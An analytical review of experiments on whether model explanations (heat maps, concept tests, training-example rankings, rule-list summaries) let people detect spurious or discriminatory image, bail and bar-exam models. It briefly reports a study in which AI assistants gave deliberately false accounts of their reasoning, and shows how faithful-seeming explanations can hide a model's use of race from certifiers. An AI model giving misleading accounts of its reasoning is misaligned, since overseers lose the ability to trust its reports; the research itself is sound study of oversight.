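The researchers trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept to rule out chance results. Besides the planted signals, they tested six parts of the hand that a radiologist would look at, such as the wrist and finger joints. TCAV detected the models that relied on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for those signals, and it rarely flagged sound models. It did poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the parts of the hand, a spurious model's results did not differ significantly from a sound model's. This does not prove that the results were the same, but nothing in them would have led the engineer to suspect hospital tags.

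They also tried to avoid needing a list of suspected defects by using ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-example ranking answers a different question, namely which training pictures did most to shape the model's answer to this one. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on a test picture t would change if a training picture i counted slightly more during training:

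I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i).

Here ℓ is the model's loss, a measure of its error, and the gradients show how that loss changes with the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a deep network, H is enormous and the estimates can be inaccurate, so the researchers trained a simpler linear model to imitate the network and calculated influence on that model instead.

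The method looked promising in a first trial in 2020. For test pictures with a spurious backdrop, 91 per cent of the top-ranked training pictures had a spurious backdrop too. The 2022 study confirmed the pattern for all three signals, but it also found that spurious models did better than sound ones on a common check of such rankings, which tests whether the top training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. An engineer who sees that the network judged a pre-puberty hand by its likeness to other pre-puberty hands will be reassured, unless she notices that all of them carry a tag.

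### How 200 people rated the models

For the human part of the study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers repeated the dog task with the same five-point scale. They randomly chose which participants to tell beforehand about possible spurious signals and kept the rest blinded. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, ranked training examples, or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk marking those the researchers report as statistically significant.

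| Explanation | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, forewarned | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad** | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| **Training examples** | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| **Control** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded participants in the control condition gave both models a 4, as one would expect if nothing in the predictions revealed the fault. All three explanations lowered the spurious model's rating to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model kept its 4, so these explanations helped people tell the models apart. Training examples lowered the sound model's rating to 3 as well, so they made people warier of both models without helping to distinguish them. In an experiment with only a spurious model, like the one with the wolves, training examples would have seemed as successful as SmoothGrad.

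The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for blinded participants, since a median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. This describes the verdicts fairly, but it doesn't separate how well people could tell the models apart from how readily they refused them. Given the ratings from blinded participants who used SmoothGrad or TCAV, a company that required a median of 4 before deployment would have blocked the spurious model and passed the sound one. A company that deployed any model not actually rejected would have released both. The blinded participants lacked the conviction to refuse the spurious model themselves, which matters a good deal if a single certifier makes the decision.

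In the control condition, forewarning lowered the sound model's median from 4 to 3 and left the spurious model's at 4, so people who knew about spurious signals but could not check for them preferred the defective model. With SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median. This is surprising, because the K-SSD results suggest that a person who knows about a visible signal should be able to find it on the map.

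Only forewarned participants with TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating of 2, the only median in the table that amounts to rejection. One plausible reason is that TCAV attaches a number to a named concept, which a heat map does not. But the warning also lowered the TCAV group's median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap between the two models stayed at one point. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in the criterion than a gain in sensitivity. The comparison with the control condition is more favorable to TCAV, because forewarned participants there rated the spurious model one point above the sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to decide between these readings.

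Knowing the defect in advance also determines which evidence a certifier looks at. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to compute heat maps for pictures that contain it, and for the class associated with it. In the hand X-rays, the tag was associated with one of five age groups. An engineer who has never thought of the tag has no reason to choose tagged pictures, or to compute heat maps for "pre-puberty" rather than another age group.

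### A difference that no one recognises

The ratings also help explain a puzzle in the CCM results. A high CCM is meant to indicate a problem, because an engineer would get no warning if the spurious model's maps looked like the sound model's. For gradient maps and the tag, it was 0.37, which the researchers' own rule of thumb classes as weak similarity, so the two models' maps were rather different even for X-rays without the tag. Yet the researchers interpret the CCM results as evidence that heat maps fail to reveal an unknown signal.

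That conclusion does not follow from the number, but it can still be right. The engineer has one model and its maps, with no sound model for comparison. Even if she had one, a slightly different scatter of bright dots over the finger bones would not make her think of a tag. A CCM of 0.37 also means little without a baseline, because two sound networks that started from different random weights might produce maps that differ just as much. The blur had an even lower CCM of 0.28, so its maps differed more, yet it was the hardest signal to find.

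Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the study within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* and pursued the objection about baselines. They built artificial heat maps for two imaginary models, one spurious and one sound. The ideal maps marked the planted stripe for the spurious model and the object for the sound one, while the useless maps were pure noise. K-SSD was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and CCM was 0.991 and 0.996. The measures therefore barely distinguish a perfect explanation from a worthless one. Adebayo and colleagues had reported SSIM values close to zero for pairs of random images, so SSIM evidently depends heavily on the kind of image and noise being compared.

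Their alternative replaces the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 sound networks on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from a single explanation if an unseen network was spurious. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. On one of the two datasets, its accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps was at least 0.98 for all three signals. It did equally well on pictures that had no signal and belonged to an unrelated class, even though their maps contained nothing that a person would notice. On the other dataset, its accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps was between 0.72 and 0.83.

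The differences behind a low CCM can carry information about the defect even when people cannot see it. Cardozo and colleagues present this as a correction to the 2022 study, and it does correct that study on what explanations contain. It is less useful to an engineer, because their classifier was trained on 140 networks of known status, all made with the same signal it later had to detect. This made it comparable to a participant who had been told in detail what to look for. Anyone able to build a hundred spurious networks for a suspected signal could more simply add the signal to some images and count how many predictions change.

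### Later evidence

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of studies with saliency maps, is more favourable and considers the maps a valuable tool for detecting bias in a model. However, the risks it lists are consistent with the ratings above. In one experiment, the maps did not enable people to tell whether a classifier was using the image or a caption printed on it. In another, AI experts who had found an apparent problem from a few examples stopped looking for other problems. In certification, people who did this could miss defects, since a model may have more than one.

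The choice of method may explain some of the poor results. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) gradually trained a network to respond to a planted trigger and checked whether its heat maps covered more of the trigger as the network learned it. In one example, coverage correlated with the network's response at 0.98 for gradient maps and 0.61 for LIME. They report that methods chosen by such tests are better at detecting spurious correlations. The test requires a trigger whose position the researchers know, so it can help an engineer choose an explanation method but not show her where to look for unknown defects.

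A heat map can mark only what is in the picture being inspected. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example in which a network mistakes a sheep for a cow. An ordinary heat map doesn't help, because the spurious signal, a red patch, isn't in that picture. The method instead finds the training picture that most influenced the answer and draws a heat map of it, in which the red patch stands out. This avoids the difficulty that CCM was meant to measure, at least when the engineer starts with a mistake she wants to understand.

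Other researchers change the pictures instead of asking people to read saliency maps. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studied a network that detects tennis rackets. The network detected 86.6 per cent of the rackets in pictures with people and 41.2 per cent in pictures without them. For one picture, the saliency map suggested that the person did not matter, but hiding the person made the network miss the racket. Across all pictures with both a person and a racket, hiding the people changed the network's answer 63 per cent of the time. The researchers' program calculates this figure for every pair of objects in the dataset and ranks the results, so nobody has to suspect in advance that the network relies on people. But the program needs an outline of every object, so it cannot test for a blur or for a tag that no one has labelled.

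More recent methods also generate the list of suspect features automatically. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) names concepts that may mislead an image classifier and then adds them to pictures. In three tests on a version of OpenAI's CLIP model, adding these concepts made the model markedly worse at recognising what the picture showed and more likely to name something that was not in it. *UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. For each suspicious cue, it collects training examples that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it. It then tests whether the classifier gives the label associated with the cue more often on these examples than on examples without the cue. Only cues that pass go on to a more resource-intensive test with rewritten texts. Such methods measure what the model does when a feature changes, so they neither confirm nor contradict the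 2022 ratings, which concern what people conclude from an explanation.

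## Faulty explanations attached to an accurate model

In the dog experiments, a misleading heat map always came from the model that the tester was judging. In 2020, Chu and colleagues ran a randomised trial that paired faulty heat maps with an accurate model. In the trial, 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Every group that saw predictions saw those of the same model, and only the heat maps differed. Some of the maps had nothing to do with the model. If people judge a model by its explanations, these maps should have made them rely on it less, but any such effect was too small for the trial to detect.

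### One model, three kinds of map

The model was a neural network that estimates age from a portrait. On the standard test pictures it was off by 5.2 years on average. In the trial its average error was 8.5 years, because Chu and colleagues chose pictures spread evenly across all ages and the model makes larger errors on older faces.

The real maps came from applying Integrated Gradients to this model, and mostly highlighted the skin around the eyes and lines on the face. The spurious maps came from a second model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds the researchers had darkened or brightened according to the person's age, so they highlighted the background as well as the face. A program made the random maps without using a model, by picking a point near the edge of the picture and scattering 50 soft blobs of colour around it.

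Participants read a short guide to the maps and instructions to consider the map before answering. Each person guessed about ten ages, and the best guessers earned double pay. The researchers measured error as the distance in years between the guess and the true age, and trust as the distance between the guess and the model's prediction. A smaller distance from the prediction means more trust. The table gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The trust column comes from a regression that allows for differences between people and between pictures.

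| What people saw | Mean error (years) | Distance from the model, relative to prediction only | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – | – |
| **Prediction only** | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | 0 | – |
| **Prediction, real map** | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| **Prediction, spurious map** | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| **Prediction, random map** | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

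The predictions clearly helped, but the maps made no significant difference to error or trust. Another group saw no maps, but the study presented the model to them as "Pat", a fallible robot teammate with a cartoon face. Their error was also 8.0 years, so the small apparent benefit of the real maps was no larger than the benefit of presenting the model this way.

### How much the trial could have missed

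Before the trial, Chu and colleagues calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a one-year difference. They collected about 827 and put the chance of detecting such a difference at 93 per cent. This treats every guess as independent, although someone who takes one stranger for older than he is will probably do it again. If m guesses by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n guesses carry as much information as

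n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten guesses each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 827 guesses are worth about 435, and the chance of detection drops to roughly 70 per cent. The regression wins back some precision by allowing for the difficulty of each picture. On the other hand, the calculation used the spread of earlier age guesses, so it says little about the power to detect a change in trust.

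The intervals are more informative because they show that people with random maps may have strayed up to a year and a half further from the model than people with no map. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that effects at the edges of the intervals would be sizeable, at 30 to 40 per cent of the baseline distance. The estimates also point in the expected direction, as people with real maps were 0.9 years closer to the model than people with random ones. In guesses where the person did better than average and the model did worse, random maps increased the distance by a year (0.1 to 2.4), although this was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

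So the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of trust, but it does rule out a collapse. If people had stopped using the predictions, their error would have returned to around 10 years, and the interval for the random-map group ends at 9.2.

### Why it made sense to keep using the predictions

Chu and colleagues present the trial partly as a test of certification, but they did not ask participants for a verdict on deployment. The model was also sound, so no participant could have made a miss by accepting a faulty one. If the random maps had led participants to rely less on the predictions, that would have been a false alarm, and it would have hurt their chances of earning the bonus.

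A map that highlights a patch of wall can mean that the age model is bad or that the software drawing the maps is broken. In this trial the software was broken, and participants had other evidence about the model. The instructions described its accuracy, and participants could compare each prediction with the face in front of them. One person with random maps complained that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it", which is a sensible policy for someone who wants to guess ages well. The researchers suspected that the accuracy statement was maintaining trust, so they hid it from two further groups with faulty maps. Those groups' guesses stayed about as close to the predictions as the other groups' guesses did.

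The same policy would not work for a certifier. On photographs with doctored backgrounds, the spurious model had an average error of 4.6 years, lower than the good model's error on ordinary photographs, so its predicted ages would have seemed right too. No group in the trial saw the spurious model's predictions together with its maps, so the results can't show whether people would have refused it. The dog and X-ray models were built to answer that question.

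The distance between a person's final guess and the model's prediction is also a crude measure of trust. Suppose the model predicts 30. One person first thinks 40, then settles on 33 after seeing the prediction. Another thinks 33 from the start and ignores the model. Both final guesses are three years from the prediction, but only the first person relied on it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers needed a guess made before the prediction appeared. They collected initial guesses from only one group, which saw no maps.

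The ratings of the maps are harder to excuse, because they concern the explanations themselves. People gave random blobs 4.71 out of 7, only two-thirds of a point less than real maps. The wording may have raised the score, because one survey item covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and a bright patch on a wall is easy to understand. Some participants saw the problem, including one who called the spurious maps "totally out of whack, like on the wall". But few wrote that the maps had changed their guesses, and someone running a certification exercise would not have learned from the average rating that a third of the maps were noise.

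### Whether people notice a bad explanation

Each participant in the age trial saw only one kind of map, which may have made the faulty maps harder to recognise. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who choose headlines with the help of AI assistants. Some assistants gave deliberately false accounts of their reasons. These accounts scored no worse than the rest when people rated each response by itself, but ranked lower when people compared responses side by side. A certifier with one model and one set of explanations also has to judge them without a comparison.

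Trust ratings also seem to detect the problem poorly. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar in design to the age trial, in which 160 people sorted buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always right, but for one group the written explanation described features of a different style. That group classified 86.0 per cent of buildings correctly, compared with 92.5 per cent for people given correct explanations and 87.9 per cent for those given advice alone. Trust in AI was 47.1 per cent with the wrong explanations, 48.8 per cent with the correct ones and 46.3 per cent in the control group. Since the control group had received no AI help, the questionnaire was probably measuring people's general attitude to AI.

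In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested heat maps at four levels of correctness. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether a short stretch contained a peak or a dip. The heat map was supposed to mark that stretch, and the researchers positioned it so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers to 20 new lines, a task on which guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

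| Share of the map in the right place | Correct predictions | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 69% | 59% |
| **70%** | 54% | 40% |
| **55%** | 53% | 37% |

Claims of understanding did fall, so some people sensed something was wrong. But more than a third of those with the worst maps said they understood an AI whose answers they could barely predict. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their actual performance only when the maps were fully correct. A certifier's own sense of whether an explanation makes sense is therefore least reliable when the explanation is bad. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports a similar gap in a test of saliency maps for language models. Its participants found explanations of correct answers more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, but their overall trust in the AI did not differ between conditions.

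A faulty explanation can change people's behaviour even if their stated confidence stays the same. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 students logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. In one, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd one out but said that the remaining words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Students did worse on puzzles where the right answer came with a bad reason than on those where it came with a good one, but their confidence did not fall significantly. Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students had not noticed the bad reasons. This inference is odd, because a student who rejects a correct answer after reading a silly argument for it has presumably reacted to the argument. With so few students, confidence may also have fallen without the change being statistically significant. *My,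 my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, provides a more direct counterexample. Participants judged whether songs were winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of those who received bogus explanations followed the AI.

Medical training seems to make people more responsive to a bad saliency map. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Three radiologists had scored how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Poor saliency maps helped participants catch wrong advice but also made them more likely to reject correct advice. When the quality of the map didn't match the quality of the advice, in either direction, their accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than with no explanation. Chu and colleagues had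 looked for this reaction in people guessing ages from faces and didn't find it, perhaps because doctors know where in the lung to look for a given finding, and may have less confidence in their reading of an X-ray than most people have in their impression of a face.

The same doctors and students accepted written explanations more readily. When the advice was wrong but the text was comparatively accurate, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. They liked the text best, and on average they judged the model with saliency maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although both were the same classifier with the same accuracy. This complicates certification, because people formed different opinions of one model depending on how it was explained.

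Adding more explanation can increase people's trust in a model's mistakes. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, showed six radiologists 36 lung nodules with a model's estimate of how likely each was to be cancerous. A third of the cases had only the estimate, a third added scores for features such as roundness and sharpness of the margin, and the rest also had example images for each feature. When the model was right, the radiologists were fairly confident in it regardless of how much explanation they saw. When it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation, and their own diagnoses were worst with the fullest version. Six radiologists is a very small sample, and each version used 12 different nodules, so part of the trend may be due to the cases. The radiologists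 also saw a single flat image instead of scrolling through a scan as they normally would, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model.

The form of the explanation matters in larger samples too. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to tell three species of wild bee apart. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction, with or without a confidence score, agreed with it about half the time. Agreement was 45 to 48 per cent with explanations that marked relevant concepts, such as the colour of a body part, and 63 to 69 per cent with similar training pictures. Three photographs of similar bees are persuasive, and they are just as easy to find for a wrong label. The training examples in the X-ray study had a similar weakness.

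Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked for a display that would help people notice language models' errors. School-leavers judged answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems that they mostly could not solve themselves. The table shows how often people accepted the answers, with d′ calculated from the pooled figures.

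| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| **Summary of the model's reasoning** | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| **Argument that the answer is right** | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| **Full reasoning trace** | 76% | 55% | 0.57 |
| **Arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other displays mainly persuaded them. The pooled figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the full trace could tell right from wrong about as well as those who saw the arguments for and against, but they were more willing to accept any answer. With only 25 people per group, the six-point gap in accepted wrong answers between the first row and the last could easily be chance. Still, compared with no explanation,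 only the arguments for and against both improved discrimination and reduced acceptance of wrong answers, apart from a one-point drop in acceptance with the summaries.

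## Explanations that win approval for discriminatory models

An explanation can lead people to approve a bad model even when the explanation contains no error they could catch. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed this in 2019 with a model for bail decisions, in which a US judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes free or waits in jail until the trial. Judges should release only people who will not flee or commit another crime, and the model predicts both. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Nearly everyone who read the model's actual rules refused, while most of those who read a summary that didn't mention race or gender agreed.

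### One bail model, four displays

The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each, including age, race, housing and criminal record. Before building a model, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students, all with at least some knowledge of bail decisions, which features it should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender got by far the most votes for exclusion, while past jail terms and past failures to appear in court got the most for inclusion. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the first pair "prohibited" features and the second pair "desired" features.

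The researchers then deliberately built a model that uses race and gender and ignores the two desired features. The model is a list of if-then rules, one of which classifies a Black man who does not pay rent as risky. It classified 83.28 per cent of the defendants in the test data correctly. Most models that need explaining are unreadable, but the researchers made this one readable so that some participants could judge it directly.

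Other participants saw one of three rule lists that imitate the model. Everyone answered the same yes-or-no question about deployment and gave a reason.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model's own rules** | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| **Explanation 1** | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
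| **Explanation 2** | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| **Explanation 3** | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelities are too similar to account for such different verdicts, and participants mostly cited whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. They had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but it evidently did little to make those who saw the first or third explanation more cautious.

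Only 41 people took part in this phase, so the groups were tiny. The percentages fit 1 approval out of 11, 7 out of 10, 1 out of 10 and 8 out of 9, which leaves one person unaccounted for. On those numbers, 2 of the 21 people who saw race and gender approved the model, against 15 of the 19 who did not see them, and a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani think the desired features probably produced the smaller gap between 70 and 88 per cent, but that gap could be due to chance, since two different answers would have erased it.

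The 70 per cent approval rate fits poorly with their theory of how people decide. In that theory, a user trusts a model if the explanation is accurate enough, contains the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. Such a user would reject the model after seeing Explanation 1, which has no desired features, but most participants approved it. Leaving out race and gender seems to have been enough to persuade them.

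Skill could not have helped the people who saw Explanation 3 detect the discriminatory model. Suppose a second company sells a model that does work by those rules. An honest explanation of its model would be the same rule list, so a certifier who has only the list must approve both models or refuse both. Sensitivity, the d′ of signal detection theory, is then zero for everyone, including law professors. The testers in the dog experiment had some evidence to judge by, because their maps highlighted the canyon and the snow. The bail study had no acceptable model to compare with the bad one, so it gives a miss rate but no false-alarm rate.

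Six of the surveyed students took part in a follow-up instead, in which they could question the model through software that builds explanations on request. For example, a judge might ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get a rule list organised by race. One of the six approved the model. That is close to the 9.1 per cent among people who read the actual rules, although with six people the true rate could be as high as about 64 per cent. The approach also depends on users asking the right question and the software giving explanations that don't mislead them. Most people would ask about race first in a bail model, but other defects are less obvious.

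### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

As the example of the X-rays with dark borders showed, even perfect fidelity does not rule such explanations out. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof needs only two features. Let x₁ be a desired feature and x₂ a prohibited one, and suppose that the two are equal for every person in the population. The values follow a standard bell curve, and the true outcome is 1 whenever x₂ is at least zero. The model B and the explanation E are

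B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise;

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the share of people for whom the explanation E and the model B give different outputs. Because x₁ always equals x₂ in this population, L is zero and fidelity is perfect, yet the model uses only the prohibited feature and the explanation mentions only the desired one. Their outputs would differ for someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, but the population contains no such person, so a fidelity test will never include one. To detect the difference, someone has to make up such a case and run the model on it, much as Adebayo and colleagues pasted tags onto X-rays that had none.

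Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, and a second theorem covers the ordinary case. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it uses the desired features and avoids the prohibited ones. Let ε_R be the share of cases on which the best acceptable model differs from B, and let ε_A be the extra error that comes from requiring an acceptable explanation of that acceptable model. If E is the best explanation of B with no restriction on features, then some acceptable explanation of B has an error of at most

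L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

The term ε_R appears twice because the proof goes from B to its acceptable substitute and back. If L(E, B) and ε_R are each 1 per cent and ε_A is half a per cent, the total is 3.5 per cent. A certifier who insists on 95 per cent fidelity could therefore receive an explanation that never mentions race for a model that uses it. A strict threshold protects against this only when the prohibited features carry information that the other features lack. Race often does not, because features such as postcode can stand in for it.

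Average fidelity can also hide disagreements concentrated in one group. An explanation with 98.2 per cent fidelity differs from its model on 180 of 10,000 defendants. If all 180 belong to one group of 1,000 people, fidelity for that group is only 82 per cent. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, mention comparing fidelity across groups as a proposed check, but note that any imperfect explanation will show some difference between groups. The check would reveal no difference in the two-feature example, because the explanation always agrees with the model.

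### What made the bail model untrustworthy

The researchers counted approval of the model as a mistake because 10 out of 11 participants in another group refused it after reading its rules. The correct verdict was therefore that group's opinion on whether the rules were acceptable. The model's accuracy of 83.28 per cent did not affect this verdict, and no one compared the model with an alternative.

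The students liked the rule list in Explanation 3 and rejected the bail model, although the two would be about equally accurate if a court used the rule list to label defendants. The rule list and the model give the same output for 98.2 per cent of defendants, so their accuracy can differ by at most 1.8 points. The students objected to the grounds for the decisions much more than to the decisions.

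There are good reasons to care about the grounds for a model's decisions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that courts in the United States apply heightened scrutiny to government decisions based explicitly on race. Two rule lists that agree on old cases may also disagree when the population changes. And accuracy is a weak defence of this model, since Explanation 3 shows that rules without race or gender can come within 1.8 points of its accuracy.

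But Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that removing protected traits can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Among defendants with comparable records, women usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men. A score that ignores gender therefore overstates women's risk and can keep them in jail without good cause, so Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions turned to gender-specific tools. A certifier working from the students' list of prohibited features would reject such a tool. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a 2023 analysis of diabetes screening found that Asian patients with a risk of 1.15 per cent under a race-blind model had diabetes at a rate close to 2 per cent. Using the model would exclude people who would benefit from screening.

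People's views on prohibited features are less fixed than the bail survey suggests. For *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) asked members of the public, computer scientists and lawyers about bail algorithms. All three groups initially preferred algorithms without race and gender, often in moral language. After reading two paragraphs about how leaving these features out could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants, respondents were substantially more willing to include them. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 100 online workers, in which 21 per cent considered the use of race fair. That share rose to 42 per cent when the question stipulated that race made predictions more accurate. For gender, the share rose from 26 to 55 per cent.

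Opinions also vary with the respondent. According to *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), very liberal people consider the use of features in bail decisions less fair than very conservative people do. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies, lists eight properties that affect whether people find a feature fair, including whether it is relevant and whether it describes something people chose. Only some of the eight concern the feature's link to the outcome. A different sample of students, or the same students given a paragraph about women's detention rates, might have drawn up a different list and produced a different "correct" verdict. The bail study's main result still holds, because people judged the same model by the same standard and were wrong about what it used. But anyone who relies on such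 a verdict should know that it certifies a list of features, and that nobody told the students what removing those features would do.

### True details about a bar exam model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) reports an experiment with a model that is indefensible on either standard. The model predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes.

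The data cover 20,000 candidates who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. The model's accuracy on them is 93.7 per cent, but 94.8 per cent of candidates passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate. The two figures also imply that the model's wrong predictions of failure outnumber its correct ones by 11 for every 1,000 candidates, so most of the Black men it predicted would fail had passed.

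"Trust junk" is the term Wall, Matzen and colleagues use in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* for displays that raise trust but have no meaningful connection with the model or its data, such as the logo of a respected organisation. The name plays on "chart junk", decoration that clutters a graph. The team reviewed 65 papers and collected nine design choices that researchers had credited with raising trust, including high stated accuracy, information about a system's origins, and more views of the data. Each can help or mislead users, whether or not anyone intends to deceive them. Wall and colleagues did not test this, so Correll and colleagues built a display that combined several of the choices.

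The display came in three sizes:

- **Baseline.** Participants saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system.
- **Model.** This version added the size of the dataset and statistics on the model's accuracy.
- **Everything.** This version also added charts of how the candidate compared with others on each feature, and short profiles of the three most similar candidates in the data.

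Every item was true, but none showed that the model used only race and gender, and the charts of grades and test scores suggested that it used much more.

After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, 83 online participants remained, with 28 in the Baseline group, 27 in the Model group and 28 in the Everything group. Participants looked at eight candidates and said whether each would pass. They then answered questionnaires on trust in the model, satisfaction with the explanation, and fairness.

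| | Baseline | Model | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the model** | 69.5% (both groups together) | | 82.6% |
| **Trust score** | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| **Satisfaction with the explanation** | 26.4 (both groups together) | | 34.2 |
| **"Fair across race" (1 to 7)** | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The Everything group agreed with the model significantly more often than the other groups and was more likely to follow it when it was wrong. It was also more satisfied with the explanation. Its trust score was significantly higher than the Baseline group's. The Model group's score fell between the two and was not clearly different from either.

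The results on fairness are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers asked four questions, about race, gender, bias in general and ethics in general. Only the question about race showed a significant difference between groups (p = 0.035), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four questions. The averages on the other three differed in the expected direction, and with fewer than 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. So there is good evidence that the extra detail increased trust and agreement, but only weak evidence that it made the model seem fairer.

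No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions, and only three, one per group, identified part of the basis for them. One of these three, for example, named race but also family income, which the model ignored. In the Baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written answers, and 8 said that important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were rarer in the groups with more information. The researchers also counted 19 passages that called the model fair. One law student objected to the model on the ground that a person is more than grades and class rank, neither of which the model used.

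Participants did not say whether they would deploy the model, so these results measure trust and reliance rather than certification verdicts. The study also had no sound model for comparison, and the same charts and accuracy figures might well have raised agreement with a good model by as much. Every group saw some trust junk, since even the Baseline display mentioned the university. No group saw a useful explanation, such as a chart of which features mattered, so the study doesn't show how many people would have rejected the model if they had seen one.

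### Leaving things out and adding things

In the bail study, Explanation 3 replaced the features that mattered with others that predict the same outputs, and readers had no sign that anything was missing. In the bar exam study, by contrast, people could see the eight predictions throughout, including a pattern by race and gender, and those with the least to read noticed it most often. Removing material might therefore help readers of a cluttered display, but readers of a display that omits important features need more information, such as the answer to a question about race.

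The Everything display was also selective, which makes the contrast less clean than the term "trust junk" suggests. For the three similar candidates, it showed the real exam results, not the model's predictions. Many Black men in the data had passed, so a reader could see similar candidates passing without learning that the model would have failed every Black man among them. Correll and colleagues call this cherry-picking, and they also left out statistics that would have exposed the rule. The similar candidates and the feature charts appeared together, so we can't tell whether the quantity of information or this particular choice raised agreement. I suspect the similar cases did, given how persuasive similar pictures were in the bee experiment, but a fourth group would have settled the question.

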